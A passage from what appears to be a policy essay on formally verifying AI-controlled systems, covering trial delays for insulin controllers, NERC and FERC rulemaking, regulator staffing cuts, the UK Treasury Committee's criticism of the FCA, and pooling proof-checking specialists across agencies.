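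Some parts of verification will not speed up as much. An insulin controller's proof depends on assumptions about patients, and better proof tools cannot shorten a six-month trial that tests those assumptions. If a manufacturer had to repeat such a trial for every model, V could not fall below six, and with D = 6 the verified system would always trail by at least a factor of two. This is another reason to base the proof on facts about the patient and the pump, which do not change when the manufacturer retrains the AI.

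AI does much less to shorten the first delay. It can help staff draft text and sort comments, but the law still requires NERC to give the industry notice and a chance to comment, and FERC to review what NERC files. Companies also need time to read a proposal and decide how to vote.

### Regulators' staff and expertise

Any of these remedies would need people who can judge a specification, and regulators have been losing staff. In March 2025 the US health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA. It said the cuts would not affect device reviewers, but the FDA had already dismissed some of them that February, including AI specialists, and then asked a number of them to return. The SEC had about 4,200 employees in May 2025, roughly 15 per cent fewer than a year earlier. These totals do not show how many of the remaining staff could assess a formal proof, but probably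 few could.

NERC relies on volunteers from the industry, but membership of its ballot body fell by 15 per cent between 2017 and 2024, according to its task force. Four of the ten voting segments have never had enough members for their votes to carry full weight. Some companies told NERC that they could not keep up with the number of proposals. A technical standard on proofs would add to the volunteers' work, and the companies most likely to take part might be those with AI products to sell or large AI projects to protect.

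The House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised regulators in January 2026 for a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. More than three-quarters of British financial firms were already using AI, and the committee thought waiting exposed consumers and the financial system to serious harm. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year and wanted regulators to run stress tests based on AI-driven market shocks.

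The FCA had argued that its existing rules already covered AI and that detailed new ones could soon become outdated. That is a reasonable argument against rules about particular models, but a weaker one against requiring firms to prove that a hard block works, because that requirement would stay the same whichever model sent the orders. Waiting for more evidence can also delay rules for years, as it did with inverters. NERC had some evidence in 2016, but a binding duty took another ten years.

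Regulators could share the few specialists who can check proofs. Someone who can check the proof of a limit on insulin doses can usually check one for a limit on trading orders, since the logic is much the same. The FDA, FERC and the SEC could use one team for this, while their own doctors, engineers and market experts judged whether the proofs' assumptions were true.
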